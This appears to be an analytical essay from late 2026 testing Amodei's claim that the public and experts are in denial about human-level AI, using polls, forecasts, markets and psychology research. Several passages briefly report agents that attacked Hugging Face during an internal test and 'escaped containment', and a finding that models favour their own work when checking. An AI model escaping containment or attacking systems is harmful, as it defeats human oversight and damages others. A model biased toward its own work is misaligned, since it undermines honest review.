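| Runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Fast text output; rough estimates of 120,000 to 1.2 million copies | Speed met for text, copies probably close |
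| Copies work separately or together | About 1,200 agents communicating in July | Met in basic form |

A system has to satisfy all six parts of Amodei's definition of powerful AI at once, and no publicly available system did so by early December 2026. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, which may come somewhat closer.

The parts of the definition that depend mainly on hardware are nearly in place. The third part is the furthest behind, which limits the value of the others. If a company runs a million copies of an AI analyst whose work needs checking, it must either find enough people to check them all or trust the copies to check one another. But Epoch found that models prefer their own work to a person's even when the person's is better.

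## What the public, specialists and investors believed

Amodei complained that people didn't see human-level AI coming. Opinion polls seldom measure this, because they don't distinguish between having heard of AI, worrying about it, expecting it to match people soon, and changing one's plans because of it. Someone can worry a great deal about fake videos while assuming that her own job is safe until she retires, and someone else may expect superhuman machines by 2030 and look forward to them. Amodei's tsunami remark concerns expectations and, by implication, plans, since people who expected human-level AI soon would presumably prepare for it.

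### The public in February

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February and completed the day before the interview came out. In the survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one.

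About half of them (49%) used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although Pew had changed the question slightly. Searching for information was the most common use. Only 6% used Claude. Most people's idea of AI therefore probably came from looking things up in ChatGPT, which shows little of what a coding agent can do.

YouGov polled Americans for The Economist a few days earlier, from 13 to 16 February, and found that 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 7% expected an increase. But 54% also thought companies were investing too much in AI, and only 4% thought too little. These answers seem somewhat inconsistent, because AI that could replace many workers would presumably earn back a lot of investment. Perhaps people took the second question to be about what is good for the country rather than whether the spending would pay off.

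In March, a slight majority of respondents told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the public is in denial. Yet people didn't feel better informed. In the same poll, 45% said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier.

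### Worry that hardly moved

AI improved greatly between February and the autumn, but the polls changed very little. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in late June whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited or more concerned, and 52% said more concerned and 9% more excited, compared with 50% and 10% a year earlier. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults taken from 24 to 28 September. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, almost the same as Pew's figure in February, and 8% too slowly. A YouGov poll in May found 71% for "too fast", but its question was slightly different.

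Gallup (2026) did find that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. But it had been 40% in 2023, when even the best chatbots reasoned poorly by current standards. Since the worry was just as common then, it can't be mainly a response to what AI did in 2026.

People with more experience of AI are also no more worried about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March about how they expected AI to affect the country.

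| Group | Positive | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't use AI | 11% | 46% | 23% |
| Light users | 15% | 47% | 8% |
| Heavy users | 23% | 34% | 5% |

Heavy users of AI were the least worried about it. If concern came from understanding how capable the models were, they should have been more worried than others. People who like AI are also more likely to use it, which may explain the pattern. Either way, widespread concern in a poll is poor evidence that the public expects human-level AI.

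### When the public expects human-level AI

Few pollsters ask when human-level AI will arrive, and the answers they get are strange. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a January 2019 report, asked Americans when machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person at each task. On average, they gave a 54% chance that it would happen within ten years. This was before GPT-2 came out, and seven years before Amodei said society was in denial. The figure may not show that the public expected human-level AI, because 54% is close to what people would say if they had no idea and picked a number near the middle.

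Later polls asked people when they expected human-level AI. On an undated page, Public First, a British polling company, reports that 55% of Americans expected AI to match human intelligence before 2040, down from 56% a year earlier. Public First (2025) found that just over 21% expected AGI before the end of this decade. That 21% doesn't mean the public has become more sceptical since GovAI's 54%, because Public First's figures are shares of people and GovAI's is an average probability.

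In the summer of 2026, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* asked whether AI was better or worse at thinking than various people. Americans rated it better than humans by 4 percentage points, and better than high school students by 27. By one loose standard, then, slightly more people thought AI had already passed the human level than thought it hadn't, which is more than Amodei was claiming.

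In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked when AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median answer was 2030 among AI experts and 2037 among the public. This supports Amodei's claim, because on this question the public expected progress to take much longer than experts did. However, few members of the public have reason to know how long a software task takes.

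There is even less data on whether people changed their plans. In Pew's February survey, fewer people expected AI to harm them personally (31%) than expected it to harm society (40%), which suggests that some saw it as a problem for other people. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans had thought about AI's long-term effects with some frequency, but that doesn't show whether they chose a different degree or saved more money as a result. The polls are also poor at showing trends. Our World in Data describes long-run, comparable opinion data on AI as rare, and one of the two series it follows measures whether people think robots will *ever* surpass human intelligence, but not when they expect it to happen.

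### India and other countries

Kamath's audience was mainly Indian, and many Indians had barely heard of AI. In Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, only 14% of Indian adults said they had heard or read a lot about it, compared with about half in the United States, Germany and Japan. Most Indians may simply have known too little about AI to expect it to reach human level.

Public opinion outside America is also different. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on Ipsos surveys in 30 countries. In many of them, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025. In 2024, about two thirds of respondents agreed that AI would profoundly change people's daily lives in the next three to five years. They expected rapid change, but AI well short of human level, such as a good translation app, might meet that expectation.

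Amodei was wrong in February if he meant that the public hadn't noticed how fast AI was advancing or wasn't worried about it. He was probably right that most people didn't expect human-level AI within a few years and hadn't planned for it, though the evidence about planning is limited. His description fits somewhat better in December, because AI had advanced a great deal since February and the public's answers had barely changed.

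### What specialists expected

Many specialists had looked closely at the technology and disagreed with Amodei. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This is a judgment about method, so it doesn't imply that human-level AI is far off. Hassabis, for example, thinks one or two breakthroughs may be missing but still gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030. It is also unclear what respondents counted as a current approach, since the first reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning were only about six months old when AAAI published the results.

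Specialists' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance to every occupation being fully automatable until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so it's difficult to see why the second milestone would take another 69 years. The researchers probably answered each question separately, without having worked out a consistent view.

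Newer panels survey the same people repeatedly to track how their views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, which surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month. It also surveys the public and a group of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented 23% as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked them what share of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched events. An expert who was certain that progress would be slower, but expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected the post after readers pointed out the error.

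### How far specialists were from Amodei

LEAP asked its panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, two months after the interview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance that it would come by 2039.

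Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall probability:

0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

The typical expert saw about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. In February, Amodei had given a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, or by early 2036. LEAP's definition is stricter about covering every occupation, while Amodei's requires Nobel-level ability, but no plausible adjustment for these differences brings 20% close to 90%.

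The same experts took AI very seriously in other respects. They gave a 35% chance that its impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of agriculture or the rise of humans. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, was the most likely description of AI rose from 38% to 53%. On LEAP's ten-point scale for this question, the average rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and only 0.07 among the public.

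Independent forecasters also began to expect AGI sooner. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* tracks people who have published dates for AGI. Only one of them moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 made it earlier. The sample consists of people who publish and revise forecasts, so it overrepresents those most absorbed in the subject. Still, Amodei gave his interview as informed opinion was moving towards his view.

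### Forecasts that were too slow

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, was the only forecaster who brought his date forward in 2025. In March 2025 he had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions by several groups, including his own from the LEAP panel.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
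| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

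Todd's benchmark forecasts were among the more optimistic on the panel but still much too low, partly because he had misread low scores. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so scores that seem stuck near zero may soon rise quickly.

Forecasters did no better when events were only months away. In the spring wave, the median expert predicted that the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

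Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd notes that OpenAI seems to have solved one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

According to Todd, AI company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and not by much. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of the code fits this, since Anthropic reported reaching that share 18 months later.

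Todd is to some extent assessing forecasts from his own side, and he mostly checks benchmarks and revenue, where AI did best. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. So specialists underestimated what models would be able to do but judged the short-term economic effects fairly well. Both findings matter for the tsunami claim, because people can more easily overlook a change before its economic effects arrive.

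By September, some specialists had changed their tone. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed on which warning signs to wait for, such as AI agents escaping containment and AI solving the great mathematical problems. He thinks those signs have now appeared. Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist who once worked on safety at OpenAI, so he was never a typical sceptic, and his post shows only his own view. But his test is a good one because people set it long before they knew the result.

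Amodei's description only partly fitted specialists in February. Most expected human-level AI much later than he did, but they had considered the question and given dates. The description probably fits fewer of them in December. The spring survey came before the summer's attack on Hugging Face and the autumn's proofs, and judging by the earlier trend, both probably led specialists to forecast earlier dates.

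### The February sell-off

Investors had reacted to AI before the interview appeared, and Anthropic had caused much of this. At the end of January, the company released plug-ins that let its office agent, Claude Cowork, do legal and other professional work. On 3 February, investors sold shares in software, data and legal-publishing companies. Thomson Reuters lost about 16% of its value in a day, and Bloomberg put the day's total losses at about $285 billion. Shares in Indian IT-services companies such as Infosys fell soon afterwards. On 23 February, the day before Kamath released his interview, IBM's shares fell 13% after Anthropic described how Claude could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use.

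This doesn't look like a market dismissing the wave as a trick of the light. But a falling software share doesn't require anyone to expect human-level AI. Take a company whose profits grow 4% a year, and suppose investors want a return of 9%. Profits more than five years away then account for (1.04/1.09)^5, or 79%, of what the company is worth today. If investors come to believe there is a one-in-four chance that AI tools will wipe out those later profits, the share price should fall by about 20%:

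0.25 × 0.79 = 0.20

In this example, the company still has a three-in-four chance of surviving unharmed. Investors may also have had much weaker systems in mind than Amodei did, since writing a replacement for an expensive scheduling program doesn't require the "country of geniuses" he describes.

The essay "Something Big Is Happening" spread in the same weeks. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, posted it on X on about 9 February, and it had tens of millions of views within days. Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus and almost everybody else was carrying on as usual. He wrote that he could now describe a piece of software in plain English, leave the computer for hours and return to find it finished. He advised readers to practise with the best models every day and build up savings.

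Shumer's message was nearly the same as Amodei's, including the suggestion that others were failing to see what was close. Its enormous audience counts slightly against both men's warning that nobody is listening, but views on X don't measure belief, and the site counts people who scroll past.

### What interest rates should do

Share prices are hard to interpret because AI can help one company and ruin another. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a broader test in a January 2023 essay, which later became the academic paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. A real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation. They argue that it should rise if people expect AI to transform the economy, whether the outcome is good or bad. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have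 to offer higher returns to persuade anyone to lend.

A bond that pays $100 in ten years, adjusted for inflation, can illustrate the argument. Suppose buyers are slightly impatient, discounting the future by 1% a year, which comes to a factor of 0.905 over the decade. Suppose also that an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if they are twice as rich. The price they will pay is then:

price = $100 × 0.905 × average of 1/G

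G is the factor by which their spending grows. Over an ordinary decade, with growth of 1.5% a year, G is 1.16. I assume here that the AI boom raises it to 4.

| Chance of the AI boom | Price of the bond | Real interest rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $78 | 2.5% |
| 10% | $72 | 3.3% |
| 50% | $50 | 7.1% |
| Certain | $23 | 16.0% |

A 10% chance of extinction, which would make the money worthless, instead gives a price of $70 and a rate of 3.6%.

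If bond investors had shared Amodei's roughly even odds of powerful AI within one to three years, and had expected a boom on this scale, they would have demanded a real interest rate of about 7%. If they had expected AI to only double people's spending over the decade, the rate would still have been 5%. At the time of the interview, the US government was paying a real rate of a little under 2% on ten-year bonds.

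That was roughly half a percentage point higher than when the essay came out, and thirty-year real rates had risen by about one point. The direction fits the theory, but government borrowing and the central bank's fight against inflation can explain the rise at least as well. The ten-year rate had also been higher in October 2023, when AI was far weaker.

### Why the test is disputed

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) examined US bond yields over narrower periods, around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. On the simplest version of the theory, that would mean the new models made investors expect less growth, or less chance of an extreme outcome. That would be a surprising reaction to better models, which suggests either that markets don't believe in transformative AI or that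 the theory leaves something out.

The argument from low interest rates may leave out people who expect to lose from AI. In the bond example, suppose a buyer sees no chance of a boom but a 10% chance that AI will halve her spending, perhaps by taking her job. Money would be worth more to her in that future, so she will pay $88 for the bond, which gives her a rate of about 1.3%. A buyer who sees a 10% chance of the boom and a 10% chance of that loss will accept about 1.9%, which is close to what the bonds were paying. So low interest rates could come from investors who take AI quite seriously and are afraid of it.

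Chow, Halperin and Mazlish could reply that the wealthy people and institutions who hold most bonds also own shares that would gain from a boom. That seems right, and it weakens this objection. A more practical problem is that a trader who is sure rates will rise can lose money for years while waiting, and one who expects extinction won't survive to collect a profit if he is right. So a few well-informed people can't be relied on to push long-term rates to the correct level.

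The test works better against confident forecasts than against moderate ones. A real rate below 2% is hard to reconcile with investors seeing about a 50% chance of a huge, widely shared boom within a few years, but it is compatible with their seeing a 10% chance. In February, Amodei's description therefore fitted bond investors with respect to his own short timeline, but not software investors, who had started selling three weeks before his interview appeared.

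By December, it was even harder to argue that shareholders were ignoring AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had passed the superforecasters' year-end revenue figure in July, and Anthropic, whose products had earlier alarmed stock market investors, had filed to list its own shares. But buying shares in an AI company shows only that an investor expects customers to keep paying for its models. Customers might do that for many years without the models meeting Amodei's definition.

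## Whether disagreement with Amodei is denial

Someone who expects human-level AI in 2050 and has made no plans for it is doing what Amodei complained about. Polls can count such people, but calling this denial is a claim about their reasons, which pollsters seldom ask about.

### Four reasons for carrying on as usual

Consider four accountants, none of whom has changed her plans because of AI.

| State | What she thinks | What would change her plans |
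|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | She has only used a chatbot to plan a holiday, and doesn't know what a newer agent could do with a client's books | A demonstration |
| Reasoned disagreement | She tried an agent on her own files, found errors, and expects clients to want a human signature for many years | Better results on the same files, or clients who stop asking for the signature |
| Denial | She watched an agent do the work well, can't bear the thought of losing her profession, and decides that someone rigged the test | Very little, because she finds a new excuse for each new test |
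| Belief without action | She expects AI to do most of her work within five years, but has a mortgage and no idea what else to train for | An alternative she can afford |

A survey would record all four as unprepared. Amodei's remark about a trick of the light fits only the accountant in denial.

The sociologist Stanley Cohen divided denial into three kinds, according to what the person rejects, in *States of Denial* (2001), a book about how people and governments live with the knowledge of atrocities.

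- **Literal denial** rejects the facts. A mathematician who has seen the AI proofs of 2026 and still insists that AI has never proved anything new would be an example.
- **Interpretive denial** accepts the facts but gives them a harmless meaning. He might agree that AI helped settle the Riemann hypothesis and call it a fancy search engine.
- **Implicatory denial** accepts the facts and their meaning but rejects what follows. A university dean might expect AI to do most of her graduates' jobs by 2030, leave the degree as it is, and assume that some other department is looking into it.

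The doubters in Amodei's comparison come closest to interpretive denial, because they see something on the horizon and say it is only light. The accountant with the mortgage isn't in implicatory denial unless she has options and avoids thinking about them.

An honest argument can look like any of these kinds of denial. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus discounted AI's early proofs as recombined techniques, which looks like interpretive denial. But they gave reasons, and later proofs weakened those reasons, as new evidence can weaken any argument. Calling a view denial requires evidence of how someone came to hold it or how they respond when the facts change.

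### Experiments on misjudging growth

Psychologists have good evidence that people misjudge the kind of growth Amodei describes. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people short series of numbers and asked them to extend them. A typical series, described by Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps later the series passes 22,000. People did multiply by a constant factor, which is the right method, but their factor was far too small. It was roughly:

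assumed growth factor = (true growth factor)^β, with β usually below 0.2

With β at 0.2, a true factor of 2.7 becomes 1.2. The guess for the fifth step is then about 400, less than 2% of the right answer. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

Seeing more data points made people's estimates worse. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same rise as a series of three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw seven numbers gave estimates about a third as large as those who saw three, apparently because the steps looked smaller. Frequent AI model releases may have the same effect. Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic releases a model every two or three months, and an observer who compares each model only with the last will see small steps.

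Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, considers the 1975 study flawed and objects to how often scientists cite it. But *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) found the same bias when 122 people predicted the course of an epidemic from graphs. They badly underestimated it on ordinary graphs, even during a real pandemic, and did much better on logarithmic ones. AI researchers often use logarithmic graphs, which may be one reason they consider the same progress more significant than the public does.

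The bias can also affect what policies people support. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online studies of Americans in March 2020, when coronavirus cases were doubling every three days. In the first, people guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days, and underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they weren't simply playing down the disease. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Half of them had to make four intermediate guesses first. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the other half's, and they were more willing to support a lockdown.

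A little guided arithmetic changed people's minds, which suggests that they had made a mistake rather than avoided the truth. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which could be a sign of motivated thinking, but Lammers and colleagues connect it with President Trump's incorrect remarks about the virus. Trusting a misinformed source is closer to ignorance than to denial.

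Research on avoiding unwelcome information is more relevant to denial. Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff, in *Fantasy and Dread* (2017), let people pay to avoid a blood test for two types of herpes virus. Participants were about three times as likely to avoid the test for the more feared type. Someone who stops reading about AI because it frightens him may be doing much the same thing. But fear can also lead people to learn more, as it did when Kamath hired a developer to teach him to use AI tools.

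### The smoke-filled room and the missing fire alarm

In 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky built an argument about AI on the results: Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, reports that a student alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time. A student sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, five groups out of eight did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If the three had acted independently, each with a 75% chance of responding, at least one would have done so in 98% of groups:

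1 − 0.25³ = 0.98

The usual explanation is that each student tried to look calm while checking on the others, who were doing the same. This is the best match in psychology for what Amodei told Kamath about people who reason that nobody else seems to expect a huge change. But the students were afraid of looking silly, and nothing suggests that they found a fire too unpleasant to believe in, so this isn't denial.

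Yudkowsky points out that smoke under a door is a better sign of fire than an alarm. People leave the building for the alarm anyway, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for walking out. He argues that AGI will never have such an alarm. There may be many signs that it is close, but people will be able to dispute every one of them until AGI exists.

Yudkowsky's evidence is partly historical. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped build the first aeroplane. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel of famous AI researchers who mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two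 years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named scoring 80% or 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. Within months, a new method scored up to 70% on that test.

The panel story is stronger than the examples of Wright and Fermi, because being wrong shortly before a breakthrough needn't involve any error of reasoning. A commenter on the essay compares it to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. If breakthroughs arrive like that, a careful forecaster could keep predicting a wait of decades until the breakthrough happened. The researchers on the panel had less excuse, because they spoke confidently about the distant future but had hardly thought about the next two years.

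Events in 2026 partly supported Yudkowsky. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) recounts how safety fears took over public discussion of AI in September, triggered by the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Yudkowsky had expected any general panic to have a silly cause, such as a Hollywood film, but this one had a better basis. It still didn't produce agreement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson saw the escaped agents as a sign that he and his colleagues had long been waiting for, while Sinha calls the fear of rogue machine minds a panic and says such a wave has come at least once a year since 2023.

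People are also less passive in some emergencies than the smoke experiment suggests. The podcast Skeptoid cites a study of video recordings in which bystanders stepped in during about 90% of real public conflicts, and were more likely to do so when more people were present. Bystanders may respond differently to a fight because it is hard to mistake for anything else. Preparing a country for AI also takes many more people than the one or two needed to break up a fight.

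### What the experiments can't show about a sceptic

In all the growth experiments, the researchers knew the right answer because they had written the series themselves or could look up the case counts. Nobody can check a forecast of AGI in 2050 this way. The students also had 20 seconds for each problem, whereas many AI specialists have thought about theirs for years. Todd found that the specialists have underestimated AI too, but that doesn't show which of today's sceptics are underestimating it now.

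It is also sometimes wise to expect less growth than the curve implies. Most exponential growth eventually levels off. Coronavirus cases, for example, didn't keep doubling every three days. Someone who predicts a slowdown will seem biased rather than sensible until it happens.

### AI as normal technology

The best-developed case against Amodei's view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their argument doesn't depend on AI models being weak. The word "normal" is misleading, since their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because researchers first have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work.

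Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) answers common misreadings. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so society has many chances to shape the result after a model exists. They also argue that the obstacles mostly lie outside the models, so better models won't remove them. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

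They also object to counting access to AI as adoption. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Use has grown a great deal since then, but these figures show how large the gap between access and adoption can be.

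By November 2026, AI had produced its famous proofs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace. They say many AI chief executives expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and link to Amodei's 2024 essay as an example. They are equally critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. If clinical trials would delay drugs that AI discovers, they want to find out how to make the trials faster.

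A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with five in the laboratory and seven in trials and approval. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, the total falls to 7.5 years, so the whole process is only 1.6 times as fast. Even instant discovery would make it only 1.7 times as fast. The general rule is Amdahl's law:

overall speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

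Here p is the share of the time that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster it makes that share. To fit a century of progress into ten years, the steps that AI can't speed up must take less than a tenth of the original time.

Amodei himself explained this law to Kamath, without the formula, when they discussed India's IT companies. He said that once software becomes easy to write, the slower parts of the business, such as client relationships and knowledge of how institutions work, become the limit and gain value. He made the same point with his story about radiologists who kept their jobs and with his appeal to comparative advantage, by which a person who does the last 5% of a task becomes far more productive, although he added that this gets harder once AI does 99%. Amodei could have accused a sceptic who made these three arguments of explaining the wave away.

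### Is diffusion an excuse?

Patel put the opposite objection to Amodei in February. He called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He argued that AI workers should be easier to take on than people, because an AI can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learns with its copies. An employer can also copy an AI that has already proved itself, which is much safer than hiring a stranger. Yet employers still go to the trouble of hiring people, and pay them more than $50 trillion a year. Patel concluded that slow diffusion couldn't explain why AI wasn't doing more of the work.

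Amodei replied that AI does take time to spread, though less than any earlier technology. He said large companies were adopting Claude Code unusually quickly, but still many months after start-ups, because they have to get it past their lawyers and security and compliance staff. He described one fast exponential for what models can do and a second, lagging the first, for their spread through the economy.

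His example is good because a developer at a bank and a developer at a start-up can use the same tool, so weak models can't explain why the bank is slower. But it only explains a delay of months, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on obstacles that last for decades. Air traffic control is a better example of those. Patel was also partly right, since even the best models still failed Epoch's workplace tests in November, and compliance departments didn't cause those failures.

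Amodei accepts the mechanism that Narayanan and Kapoor describe but disagrees with them about how long it takes. It is hard to accuse people of denial for predicting a delay that he also expects. The evidence on how long the delay will last is mixed so far. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost anyone forecast, but the effects on GDP and employment have been small.

The normal-technology position has a more serious weakness on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor say risks arise when AI is deployed, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent tools and a network connection already counts as deployment. The attack would then be consistent with their claim, but outside institutions would have much less time to react than the essay assumes, because a model could be dangerous before the public knows it exists.

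Other critics dispute the premise that people will keep an important role. In September, the blogger theahura (2026) reduced the dispute to whether AI can keep gaining abilities until it can do everything a person can. If it can, theahura argues in *AI is not a normal technology*, there will be no jobs left for people, and theahura has yet to hear why it couldn't. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks AI will never be able to do a certain kind of work. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the next few decades doesn't need a permanent limit, because a machine that could do every job would still have to get permission to do some of them.

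In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, oliviahelens makes the charge of denial directly. She thinks the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. She may be right about many of its readers, but their motives have no bearing on whether its argument is correct.

### How to tell denial from disagreement

A person in denial is protecting a conclusion, so he is likely to avoid saying what would change his mind and to find a way around the evidence when it arrives. Someone who disagrees for reasons can usually say in advance what evidence would persuade him. Yudkowsky's question to the panel was a test of this kind. He also proposes a test for people to use on themselves, in which someone who feels too uncertain to act imagines that everyone else shares his exact estimate and thinks it right to act on it. If acting then feels easy,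 his hesitation had more to do with other people than with the estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor do fairly well. They made two predictions that anyone can check, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also said that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to this and barely discussed it. By November 2026 it was the first item on their research agenda with Bommasani, and they planned regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. This comes close to what Yudkowsky predicted in 2017, that doubters would point to the lack of AI-written computer science papers until very near the end.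 But Kapoor and colleagues are measuring the gap and plan to repeat the measurement, which someone in denial would have good reason to avoid.

Five months before Amodei's interview, they wrote that AI adoption "feels like a tsunami" in a way the internet never did. They had first dismissed this feeling as a cognitive bias, but then found what they considered a real cause. Computers and internet access spread slowly as prices fell, which gave people years to get used to them. New AI abilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Amodei was mocking this kind of explanation, in which something looks like a tsunami but isn't one. But theirs is specific and backed by reasons, and he would need to answer it.

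The core of their position is weaker. They wrote that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt their views, and that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. They decline to describe 2035 when asked. This is consistent with a thesis that is more about AI's effects than its abilities, but it means none of 2026's proofs could count against them. They should say how quickly the economy would have to change before they gave up on "decades".

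Yann LeCun is harder to judge. He said he couldn't imagine building agents without a world model, but working coding agents now exist. He could argue that programming is an unusually forgiving test, or that the agents have learned a crude world model, and either might be true. It would start to look like interpretive denial if he redefined "agent" every time one succeeded. He left Meta to build the kind of AI he believes in, which suggests he is sincere but also gives him a strong reason to hope he is right.

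### The same tests for believers

People can also have motives for believing that human-level AI is near. The head of an AI company has an obvious financial motive, and another motive is the pleasure of having seen it coming when others didn't. The smoke experiment applies to believers too. At a company where everyone expects AGI within a few years, a new employee who doubts it may feel as foolish as a student running out of a room where everyone else stays calm.

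By the first test, theahura's position is weaker than the one it opposes. It includes no date and no result that would count against it, because it assumes that AI will later do any task it can't do today. In theahura's words, the conclusion is "almost tautological", but many readers of the normal-technology essay find the opposing view nearly true by definition too. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that each worldview seems obvious to people who already hold its assumptions.

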